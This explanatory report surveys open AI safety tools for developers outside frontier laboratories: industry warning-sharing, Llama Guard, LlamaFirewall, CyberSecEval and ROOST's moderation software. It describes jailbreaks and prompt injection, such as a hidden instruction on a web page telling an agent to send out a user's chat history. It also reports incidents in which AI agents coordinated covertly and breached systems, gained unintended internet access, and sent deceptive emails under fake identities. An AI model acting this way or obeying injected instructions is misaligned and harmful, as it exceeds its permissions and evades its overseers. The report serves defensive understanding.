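# Open safety tools as protection for AI developers outside the frontier

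## What warnings do developers outside the leading laboratories miss?

Open safety tools are free models, software, benchmarks and datasets that anyone can download. They help people who build or run AI systems to catch harmful content, resist attacks and test for unsafe behaviour. They matter most to developers with few other sources of information, because part of what the AI industry knows about how its systems fail never becomes public. The largest companies share some of this knowledge with one another in confidence. A start-up, a small platform or a laboratory that gives its models away is left out of this exchange and has to rely on public information. How much it misses depends on which companies take part and what they tell each other.

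### Who is inside and who is outside

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are frontier developers and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that started in 2023. The Forum's executive director listed them for a US congressional subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its papers and news up to July 31, 2026, shows no new members since.

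An outside developer builds or deploys AI models but does not receive the warnings that frontier developers share among themselves. Some are highly skilled. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, names Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, Chinese makers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) that come close to the American frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* lists Mistral AI, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab among the firms that agreed in March 2026 to develop open models with the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), SpaceXAI, another outside developer, helped found the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July to argue that open models are "defensive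 assets, not liabilities". None of these companies belongs to the Forum, though some may get warnings informally or from a government. Outside developers also include thousands of firms that train no models themselves and run one they downloaded.

The stronger laboratories outside the Frontier Model Forum could probably meet its capability requirement but would find its other conditions harder. The Forum's *Our mission* counts a model as frontier if it outperforms everything that has been in wide deployment for at least 12 months, and a laboratory some months behind the leaders could pass that test. The Forum's *Membership* also requires a firm to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for handling them, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, support outside research and evaluations, and help fund the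 Forum for at least three years. A ten-person company running a customer-service chatbot would not qualify.

### The Forum's private channel

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about dangers specific to frontier AI. As the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains, only member firms take part, and what they share has to fit one of three categories:

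- Vulnerabilities are exploitable flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as an input that gets round the safeguards or a way to poison training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might pass on the identity of a suspected attacker, the route the attacker took, or technical traces that help others to spot the same activity.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

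The scheme for sharing warnings is deliberately narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, argues that a small set of well-defined risks brings together the teams who build the defences and spares them irrelevant information. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, which include improving safeguards, designing evaluations and generating synthetic training data to close a known gap. Harassment, spam and most of what a small platform's moderators face each day have no obvious place in the scheme, so an outside developer loses little there. The warnings it misses concern rarer and more serious risks. Some of them could still bear on other harms, since a trick that gets a model to help with hacking may also work for other requests.

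The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had used the agreement to exchange information in all three categories, including "jailbreak repositories", collections of inputs or techniques that defeat a model's safeguards. They had also used the channel to write guidance and build evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology and cybersecurity that a researcher and an attacker might word in the same way. The Forum plans to distribute more artefacts of this kind that it considers too sensitive to publish because of their information hazards, meaning true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. A list of attacks that work today is close to a pure case, because it is useful to defenders and attackers alike. Any freely downloadable tool that included a current list would give attackers access to it too.

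How well the channel works is hard to judge from outside. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, called the details of its implementation and use unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's later brief, published in May, credits the exchange with concrete safety and security improvements at member firms. But the Forum runs the exchange itself, and the brief doesn't give the number of warnings, an example of a flaw fixed because of one, or a figure for how fast they travel. It would be a mistake to assume that members are always warned and that developers outside the Forum hear nothing.

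Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum may eventually gain access to the information its members share. The Forum intends to pilot sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and in May it repeated its aim of including more frontier companies. Starting with them makes sense if the main fear is a leak, but it means small platforms would have to wait longer. Mandatory incident reporting would not be a substitute, because reports usually go from a company to an authority and no further.

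Some of the Forum's work is public. In November 2026 it released a scheme for grading cyber jailbreaks, which Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened to CVSS, the common severity score for software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* proposes scoring how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it opens, and how easy it is to deploy and to discover. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21. Outside developers can use the scheme to decide which known problems to fix first, but they still have to find the problems.

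### The government's review

A developer might also learn about a dangerous capability from a government that tests its model. Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers already have voluntary channels to the US government, including one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, and on August 4 the White House went through it with invited companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed-source models, that the government did not plan to publish it, and that companies without an invitation did not know what it contained. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies.

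The exemption may not have lasted. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials had told the industry at the same round of meetings that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. By August 13, the White House was reportedly preparing to make that change, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift* (2026). Officials finalised the framework that month, but according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, they had still not released it in September. It is therefore uncertain whether the framework now covers open-weight models.

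Opinions differ on whether exclusion hurts a laboratory. An excluded laboratory avoids a review of up to 30 days. But Nolan found that smaller and open-source laboratories worried customers would move towards "government-approved" closed models, and that companies were unsure whether they could submit an open-weight model. A laboratory that cannot submit its model also misses what the testers would have told it.

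### What outside developers can download

The open tools fall into four rough groups. Filters, of which Meta's Llama Guard is the best known, check a model's inputs and outputs. Moderation software, the speciality of the non-profit ROOST, helps a platform's staff review content and act on it. Benchmarks such as AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, test a model on a fixed set of prompts and grade the answers. Red-team datasets contain inputs that people or programs wrote to provoke unsafe behaviour, and developers use them for testing or training.

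Most of the filters are guard models, separate models that read a prompt or a response and judge whether it is safe. The surrounding software then blocks the text or lets it through. Anthropic runs classifiers of this kind alongside its Claude Fable 5 model to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses, so filters at the frontier and outside it share the same basic design but differ in the knowledge that went into their training.

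Attacks on these systems take two main forms. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input designed to make the model do what its safeguards forbid. In a prompt injection, the user may be innocent, and an attacker tries to take over the model's behaviour by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that it reads. The damage depends on what the model can access. Meserole warns about agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) that can access private data, read untrusted content and also communicate with the outside world. An attacker who plants text where such an agent will read it may be able to make it send the private data out.

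Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Its results are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. A low rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of success over many attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. For chemical-weapons jailbreaks on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, that chance was 5.7%. If attempts were independent, which real ones are not quite, an attacker who made twenty would have about a 69% chance (1 − 0.943²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

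The opposite error is the false positive. A safeguard's false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, and even a low rate can overwhelm a service with false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical platform handles a million messages a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful. If its guard model catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it flags 900 harmful messages and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 96% of its alarms are false. Evaluators increasingly count both kinds of error. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) gives a higher score to models that refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

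Their comparison also suggests how far apart the two groups of developers are. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer to 44% of 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyber misuse. Every closed frontier model did so for less than 16%, and the two safest for less than 1%. These figures are not evidence that missing warnings caused the difference. A laboratory may know that its model answers such prompts and have decided not to put effort into refusals, or may expect whoever deploys the model to add a filter.

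### Three kinds of threat knowledge

A warning can be about an attack technique, a dangerous capability, or a model misbehaving on its own. The Forum's categories are slightly different, and its "vulnerabilities" and "threats" both mostly concern attacks. The difference between the three kinds of warning matters for open tools because a developer uses each kind of knowledge differently.

Knowledge of attack techniques is the easiest kind to build into a tool. Someone collects examples, trains a guard model on them or adds them to a test, and releases the result. But this knowledge becomes outdated, because attackers change their wording once a defence appears.

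Outside developers may have more warning of dangerous capabilities, the things a model can do for a person who misuses it, than it seems. Meserole argues that the hacking skills of the 2026 models followed a visible trend: in early 2025 researchers forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would climb from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year, and the leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%. A developer watching public results could have anticipated the general trend, but it cannot learn from that trend what its own model can do. Many public cyber benchmarks are also, by Meserole's account, close to saturation, with so many models near the top that the scores no longer separate them. Distillation makes the problem worse, because a developer that trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one can pick up the stronger model's capabilities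 without its safeguards.

Some incidents happen when nobody has attacked the model or asked it for anything harmful, and Nolan recounts several from the summer of 2026. Agents that OpenAI was using to evaluate an unreleased model struggled with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. They went on to share partial exploits and hand off work there, and the episode ended in a breach of Hugging Face, the main public host of open-weight models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gained unintended internet access during a test and broke into another company's service. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by two frontier models against real people and organisations, including fake identities and deceptive emails, in tests where it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety classifiers.

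A guard model that looks for harmful requests is poorly suited to catching any of this, because an agent's note to another agent can look like ordinary work. In this area, though, the companies and the institute did publicly disclose much of what happened, so outside developers could learn about it after a delay. OpenAI's researchers described the note-leaving in detail in August and traced it back to early May, though the company may not have understood it at that time.

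### Three tests for an open tool

Whether a free tool can replace a private warning depends on what information it contains, how late it is released and whether anyone uses it.

A safety tool gives developers the threat knowledge built into it: the harms it recognises, the attacks its makers trained or tested it on, and the languages and kinds of system it covers. A benchmark with no cyber prompts, for example, won't warn developers about cyber risks, however well it grades everything else.

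The delay is the time between someone first finding a problem and a protection against it working in the outside developer's product. In between, the finder has to publish, the tool's maker has to turn the finding into training examples or test items and release a new version, and the developer has to install it. Papers and software releases have dates, but the Forum publishes none for its warnings, so nobody outside it can say how many weeks ahead a member is. Delay does more harm to a laboratory that has released its model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies, than to a company that serves a model from its own computers and can put a new filter in front of it the day a warning comes.

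The simplest test, and the easiest to forget, is whether the developer uses the tool. A developer may download a guard model and never connect it, or connect it and turn it off a week later when customers complain about blocked messages. In either case, it doesn't matter what warnings the tool contained or how early it arrived.

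## How do Llama Guard and Meta's other open safeguards work?

Meta began giving away safety tools in December 2023 under the name Purple Llama. Security teams call their attackers the red team and their defenders the blue team, and purple stands for doing both jobs together. Meta's stated aim in *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) was to "level the playing field" for developers. The first release contained a filter called Llama Guard and a set of cybersecurity tests called CyberSecEval. Meta has since added tools that protect agents and now presents the collection as Llama Protections.

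### From a conversation to a verdict

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta retrained to read a piece of conversation and write a very short judgement of it, instead of continuing the conversation as a chatbot would. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version. Meta built it from the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, mainly because a small model is cheaper and easier to run.

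Every request to Llama Guard follows a template with four parts:

- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's replies
- a numbered list of hazard categories, with a plain description of what each one forbids and allows
- the conversation
- the format of the answer

Llama Guard's answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the categories that the text violates. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should label the question "safe" and the reply "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning. According to Inan and colleagues, none of the moderation services available in 2023 treated checking the user's messages and checking the AI's replies as separate tasks.

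There is also a number behind the verdict. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as a risk score between 0 and 1. Suppose the model's raw scores for the two words are z(unsafe) and z(safe), and every other token is so unlikely that it can be ignored. The risk score is then:

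p = 1 / (1 + e^(z(safe) − z(unsafe)))

The developer chooses a threshold and blocks any text that scores above it. Following the written verdict amounts to a threshold of about 0.5. A homework helper for children might block at 0.2 and a tool for crime novelists at 0.9. Changing the threshold takes a line of code and no retraining. But a score of 0.8 doesn't mean 80% of such messages are harmful, so a developer has to try several thresholds on its own traffic to find a sensible one.

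Meta trained the model for this task on a fairly small set of examples. Inan and colleagues took the opening prompts from harmlessness data that Anthropic had published in 2022, and used an internal Llama model to write both cooperative and refusing replies. Meta's red team then labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and replies, and three quarters of them went into training. Coverage was very uneven, with 3,915 prompts under criminal planning and only 89 under suicide and self-harm. All the examples were in English, and the prompts were already about a year old or more when Llama Guard came out.

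Even so, Llama Guard did well on prompts like those it was trained on. Inan and colleagues measured it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all possible thresholds and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation service 0.764. Llama Guard had an advantage there, since the same people had labelled its training and test data by the same rules. On OpenAI's test set, the two performed about equally, with 0.847 for Llama Guard and 0.856 for OpenAI's service. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and AI, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's service 0.588, although neither score is impressive.

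### Changing the category list

A developer can edit the hazard categories in the template without retraining the model. A dating app might delete the category for sexual content, and a bank might add one for requests to move money between accounts.

Deleting a category works because Meta trained the model for it. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues removed categories that the text didn't violate. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise that a certain code always meant weapons. This trained the model to apply only the categories it is given. It wasn't trained in the same way to handle entirely new categories, so for those it has to rely on the general knowledge of language it got from Llama 2.

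Inan and colleagues used OpenAI's 1,680 test prompts to measure how much a new list of categories helps Llama Guard. With its original categories, Llama Guard scored 0.837. Replacing them with OpenAI's categories raised the score only to 0.847. Adding two to four examples for each category helped more, raising it to 0.872, slightly above the score of OpenAI's own service. The high starting score suggests that the two companies' rules overlapped a great deal, which makes this an easy test of adaptation.

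Llama Guard performed worse when the test required it to name the right category. Its training hadn't distinguished between hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence in general, and it had no specific guidance on harassment or on sexual content involving minors. Adding examples to the prompt recovered some of the lost performance, but further training helps more if a developer has labelled data. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the ToxicChat training set to match an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

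The editable list of categories helps developers respond to some new threats more than others. If people start asking chatbots to write a new type of scam letter, a developer can describe the scam in a new category that afternoon and will probably catch many of the plainly worded requests. A new category won't help much against a jailbreak that disguises forbidden requests, because the model may fail to recognise them. Policy-reading classifiers, a later type of guard model, extend the idea of editable rules but have the same difficulty with disguised requests.

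### Versions since 2023

Meta has updated Llama Guard several times, mostly to keep pace with its main models. The dates below come from LLM Reference's *Llama Guard Models by AI at Meta*, except the date for the second version, May 13, 2024, which comes from OpenRouter's *LlamaGuard 2 8B*. That may be the day OpenRouter, a model-hosting service, first listed the model.

| Version | Date | Parameters | What it added |
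|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | 7 billion | First release, for text, with six harm categories |
| Llama Guard 2 | By May 2024 | 8 billion | A newer base model, Llama 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | July 2024 | 8 billion | Llama 3.1 as its base, and seven languages besides English |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | September 2024 | 1 billion | A much smaller model that is cheaper to run |
| Llama Guard 3 11B Vision | September 2024 | 11 billion | Images, one per prompt |
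| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | 12 billion | Text and several images in one model, with 14 categories |

Llama Guard 3 follows a hazard taxonomy from MLCommons, according to aiviewer's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, and so does Llama Guard 4, the latest version. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* lists the latter's 14 categories, which range from violent crimes to the abuse of code interpreters (tools that let a model run programs). The list covers two of the three capabilities of concern that the Frontier Model Forum's members warn one another about. It has a category for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons, and it mentions hacking under non-violent crimes. It doesn't include the third, model autonomy. The descriptions are only a sentence or two long, with examples such as nerve gas and anthrax, so any finer judgement about dangerous chemistry has to come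 from the training examples.

Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a model that contains many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Meta removed the specialised experts, kept the one that processes every token, and trained what remained on data from two Llama Guard 3 models, along with added examples that had several images and more text in other languages. Part of the threat data used to train Llama Guard 4 was therefore at least seven months old when Meta released it.

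Llama Guard 4's published results are lower than a developer might expect. On Meta's in-house test set, it caught 69% of harmful English replies and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. In the seven other languages, it caught only 43%, two percentage points fewer than its predecessor, and wrongly flagged 3%. With single images, it caught 41%. On prompts with several images, it caught 61%, 20 points more than the older vision model, but that model could process only the last image in each prompt.

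Llama Guard 4 also can't check facts it never learned. NVIDIA warns that detecting violations involving defamation, intellectual property and elections may require current knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where those categories matter a lot. An attacker can target the guard model itself, since it is a language model that reads untrusted text.

Meta appears to have released no successor to Llama Guard 4. LLM Reference lists it as the latest version, and Meta's developer site still offered it alongside the company's newest models in August 2026. As of December 2026, Meta's main filter is more than a year and a half old.

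### How many alarms are false

On the hypothetical platform described earlier, where 1,000 of a million daily messages are harmful, only about 4% of the filter's flags are right. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here r is the share of harmful messages the filter catches, f is its false-positive rate, and b is the share of all messages that are harmful. When b is tiny, the false-positive rate matters far more than the catch rate. If 10% of messages were harmful, 83% of the same filter's flags would be correct.

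Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful content through. The table compares the filter above with a hypothetical stricter setting and with the rates Meta published for Llama Guard 4 on English replies.

| Filter | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 900 | 100 | 19,980 | 4% |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% |
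| Llama Guard 4's published rates (69% and 11%) | 690 | 310 | 109,890 | 0.6% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because everyday messages about recipes and train times may be easier to clear than the harmless items in Meta's test set. Even so, a small company couldn't have people review every flag at rates close to these. It would have to block messages automatically and accept that some users will be annoyed, or use the filter to choose which messages get a slower second check.

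Developers also have to decide whether to filter the user's prompt, the main model's reply, or both. Checking the prompt can stop a harmful exchange before the main model writes anything. Checking the reply gives the main model a chance to handle a bad request well, for example by declining politely, and the reply is blocked only if it is harmful. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts prevented more violations but also led to more refusals. Checking both requires running the guard model twice.

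### Protection for agents

Llama Guard checks for harmful subject matter, but many attacks on agents contain none. For example, an agent planning a holiday might read a review page containing a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to a stranger. Nothing on the page is violent, sexual or hateful, so a filter built around those categories may well let it through.

Meta released LlamaFirewall for this type of problem in April 2025, on the same day as Llama Guard 4. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as a final layer of defence and reports that Meta uses it in production. The system's three safeguards check what goes into an agent, how the agent reasons, and what code it writes.

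Prompt Guard 2 checks the input. It comes in two sizes, 86 million and 22 million parameters, both tiny by current standards, and labels a text "benign" or "malicious" without naming a category. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta trained it on a large collection of known attacks and recommends training it further on examples from the developer's own application. Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) reports that the smaller model reduces delay and computation by up to 75%.

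Prompt Guard 2 can read only 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred words, so a developer has to split longer documents and scan the pieces separately. Each piece adds another chance of error. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag almost 10% of harmless documents split into ten pieces (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

AlignmentCheck uses a large language model, Llama 4 Maverick in Meta's tests, to compare the agent's written reasoning and actions with the user's original request. If the holiday planner starts preparing to send private messages to a stranger, it is no longer doing what the user asked, and LlamaFirewall stops it. Among Meta's open tools, AlignmentCheck comes closest to catching an agent that goes wrong without any attacker, because it looks for departures from the user's goal whatever their cause. It also takes a lot of computing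 power, since a second large model has to follow the agent's work, and it has less to check when an agent doesn't write its reasoning down. Chennabasappa and colleagues called it "still experimental".

CodeShield scans the code that an agent writes. It uses fixed rules to find insecure patterns, such as a database query that would let an outsider insert their own commands, and it holds the code back until the agent has corrected it. Meta first released CodeShield with Llama 3.

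Developers can add their own checks to these three, written either as a text pattern to search for or as an instruction to a language model. In Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa compared the system with Snort, Zeek and Sigma, established security tools, and hoped that researchers and developers would share detection rules "in real time". If they did, a developer that discovered an attack could warn others by publishing a rule for them to install the next day. The software allows this, but somebody has to keep writing and publishing the rules, and attackers could read them too.

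Chennabasappa said that LlamaFirewall works with any open or closed system that lets developers add security measures, so a company that has switched from Llama to a Chinese model can keep using it. The code and models are free for projects with up to 700 million monthly users, which excludes almost no one except the largest platforms.

### LlamaFirewall's test results

Meta's main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that attacks agents while they carry out tasks. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Chennabasappa and colleagues built ten agents, each connecting a different language model to the same software. Attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without LlamaFirewall. They found that switching on Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck cut the rate by 90%, to 1.75%.

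They also tested the parts separately. Prompt Guard 2 reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 3.3%, compared with 13.7% for the next-best filter. On one of Meta's private datasets, it caught 97.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks on a private dataset and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. For CodeShield, they reported that 96% of its flags were correct and that it found 79% of the insecure code, across seven programming languages. That 96% would fall for an agent that rarely writes insecure code, for the same reason that most of the alarms on the hypothetical platform were false.

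These results are strong, but Meta designed the tool, ran the tests and owns two of the datasets. Outsiders can repeat the AgentDojo test but not the ones on private data. The attacks in a private test set might also resemble those in the training set, which would inflate the filter's scores.

An outside test of Prompt Guard 2 was much less favourable. *ActGuard* (2026), a paper that proposes a competing defence, tested the filter on another benchmark, AgentDyn, with an agent running on OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model. The average attack success rate fell from 51% to 36%. But the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 35% to 20%, so the filter seems to have blocked useful material along with the attacks. Its effect varied widely with the type of task. Attack success fell from 29% to 6% in shopping tasks, but only from 80% to 79.5% in everyday-life tasks.

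The two sets of results are compatible. *ActGuard* tested Prompt Guard 2 without AlignmentCheck and on only one model, and researchers promoting their own defence have little reason to tune a competitor's carefully. For an outside developer, the variation between tasks matters more than either average. A filter that works well for a shopping assistant may do almost nothing for one that manages a calendar, and the developer won't know how well it works for its product until it runs its own test.

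### CyberSecEval

CyberSecEval is a set of tests that developers run before deployment to assess a model's cybersecurity risks, whereas filters act while a system is running.

The first version, from December 2023, measured how often a model suggested insecure code and how readily it helped with cyberattacks. Meta based these tests on public catalogues of common software weaknesses (CWE) and attackers' methods (MITRE ATT&CK). Meta found meaningful risks of both kinds in the models it tested.

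Meta's *Llama Protections* describes the later versions of the suite. The second version added harmless prompts that look suspicious, such as questions about defending a network, to test whether a model refuses too much. The third tested whether a model could run a targeted phishing conversation over several messages, or carry out an offensive cyber operation on its own. The fourth, from April 2025, focused on defence. Its new parts include AutoPatchBench, which tests whether a model can repair security flaws in software, and CyberSOCEval, which tests how well a model reasons about security incidents and threat reports. Meta developed CyberSOCEval with the security company CrowdStrike. The suite also covers prompt injection, the abuse of code interpreters and the exploitation of deliberately flawed programs.

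A developer that runs all of this learns how its own model behaves, including after modifying it, which it could not learn from a private warning. However, the tests are based mostly on public knowledge. A low score for helping attackers means that the model refused requests based on well-known methods, but doesn't show how it would respond to a method discovered last month. The tests of offensive skill also predate the strong hacking models of 2026 and, like many other public cyber benchmarks, may be close to saturation.

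### Dependence on Meta

Meta makes all these tools, and it has changed its mind about open models more than once since their last big update in April 2025. Its Llama 4 models, released that same month, disappointed many people. Meta then reorganised its AI research, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called it "even more proprietary" than its rivals' paid models because at first only selected partners could build on it. *Life After Llama* reported that the decision worried developers because many of them had built projects on Llama.

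Meta returned to open weights four months later, on August 10, when it launched Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. It also promised to open the larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 but wouldn't say whether it would release the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On October 15 it released the weights of version 1.2 as promised, under the name Muse Spark Open. The more advanced Muse Wonder stays closed, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

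No new guard model seems to have come with either open release. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes only two components, the main model and a small helper that speeds up text generation. Its test results give developers a reason to want a filter. On a version of AgentDojo called Siren, attacks on the 30-billion-parameter Glimmer model succeeded 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Google's similar-sized Gemma 4 and 40.3% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6.

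Meta built the protection for Muse Spark Open into the model itself. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions additional safety training and strong results in the risk categories Meta measured. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta's PyTorch team, says the extra training should make the model harder to misuse "without system guardrails".

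That is a sensible choice for an open-weight model. Someone who downloads the model to misuse it will not install a filter, and a careless developer may not either, so refusals built into the model still provide protection when no guard model is installed. But whoever downloads the model can weaken those refusals with further training. A start-up that runs a different model does not benefit from them, though it could have used a new Llama Guard.

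Meta still uses separate filters in its own products. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes how an independent set of models and classifiers checks requests to the company's personal agent, and its responses, for severe risks and prompt injection. Meta also runs a bounty programme that pays outsiders up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, and it hardened the agent against problems that security researchers had found in a private version of the programme. It is unclear whether these classifiers descend from Llama Guard or Prompt Guard, and Meta doesn't appear to have released them.

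Outside developers can keep the copies they have, and anyone with enough labelled examples can train them further. But when updates stop, developers no longer get newer threat knowledge from Meta, which has plenty of it. Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 came out in April 2025, a month after the Frontier Model Forum's members, including Meta, agreed to exchange warnings, so they can contain very little of what Meta has learned through that agreement.

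## What does ROOST provide, and how do policy-reading classifiers work?

A developer that relies on Llama Guard depends on Meta to keep it current. ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, is a non-profit that gathers safety software from many companies, maintains it and gives it away. It launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 with money from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* (2025) put the funding at $27 million, while ROOST reported $28 million in its launch letter.

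ROOST's founders had online platforms in mind more than AI laboratories. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up that scanned other companies' sites for spam and abuse, and cut off Smyte's customers half an hour after announcing the deal. One of them, the chat service Discord, had to build its own replacement. Platformer also reports that engineers in trust and safety, the industry's name for protecting users from abuse, were tired of rebuilding the same tools at every new employer. ROOST supplies code that a company runs on its own computers, so no supplier can switch it off. It doesn't write content rules, so each platform still has to decide what to forbid.

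ROOST's two main programs are Osprey, a rules engine that Discord donated, and Coop, a review console that ROOST acquired from the company Cove (François, *ROOST in Review*, 2025). ROOST also runs the ROOST Model Community, which collects open safety models and advice on using them.

### From a suspicious message to a ban

Osprey applies rules to events automatically, and Coop helps people review cases the rules can't resolve. Suppose a new account on a chat app for music fans sends dozens of strangers a link to cheap concert tickets that don't exist.

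1. The app sends Osprey a record of each message. Miller and Ayu, in *Osprey*, call such a record an action. It can contain whatever the app's developers choose to include, such as the sender's identity, internet address and account age.
2. Osprey checks the action against the app's rules, which the safety team writes in a simplified language based on Python. One rule might label an account "spammer" if it is less than a day old and links to a known scam site. A rule can also call other software, for example a model that scores links.
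3. If a rule matches, Osprey can tell the app to reject the message. The ticket site is new, so no rule matches and the message goes through.
4. A recipient reports the message. Coop puts it in a queue and shows a reviewer the context. The reviewer selects the policy it broke and bans the account, Coop records the decision, and the sender can appeal.
5. An analyst searches Osprey's event history for the same link, finds 40 more accounts, and writes a rule against the site. The rule can take effect within minutes.

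In the last step, a platform uses what it learned from one complaint to protect everybody else. For now, the app's own developers have to connect Coop and Osprey to do this. The two programs still operated independently when ROOST's *Coop 1.0* announced the finished version of Coop in June 2026, but ROOST was working on letting reviewers' decisions feed back into Osprey's rules.

### What users report

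Discord runs the open version of Osprey. According to Miller and Ayu, Discord's deployment handled about 400 million actions a day in December 2025 with 2,288 rules, and the average action triggered about 500 of those rules.

The social network Bluesky better illustrates what changes for a company that didn't build the tool. Its analysts used to need an engineer whenever they wanted to change a rule. With Osprey they write rules themselves, and Chang reports in *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* that the number of new rules rose from 13 to 22 a month. One rule, about 20 lines long, labels new accounts as spammers if they come from certain countries and link to a known t-shirt spam site. Each day, Osprey processes more than 45 million events for Bluesky and triggers over 100,000 enforcement actions. Bluesky also expects to save about $70,000 a year on data storage.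 It kept its own review console, Ozone, and connected Osprey to it.

ROOST lists Matrix, a decentralised messaging network, as Osprey's third user. Coop's best-known user is Kyodo, a messaging platform for communities. Kyodo's chief executive credits Coop with catching threats to children that had previously gone undetected. A second adopter, unnamed by ROOST, estimates that running its own copy of Coop cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%. Discord's *How ROOST is advancing online safety* counts more than 360 million users on platforms that use open safety tools, though Discord probably accounts for most of them.

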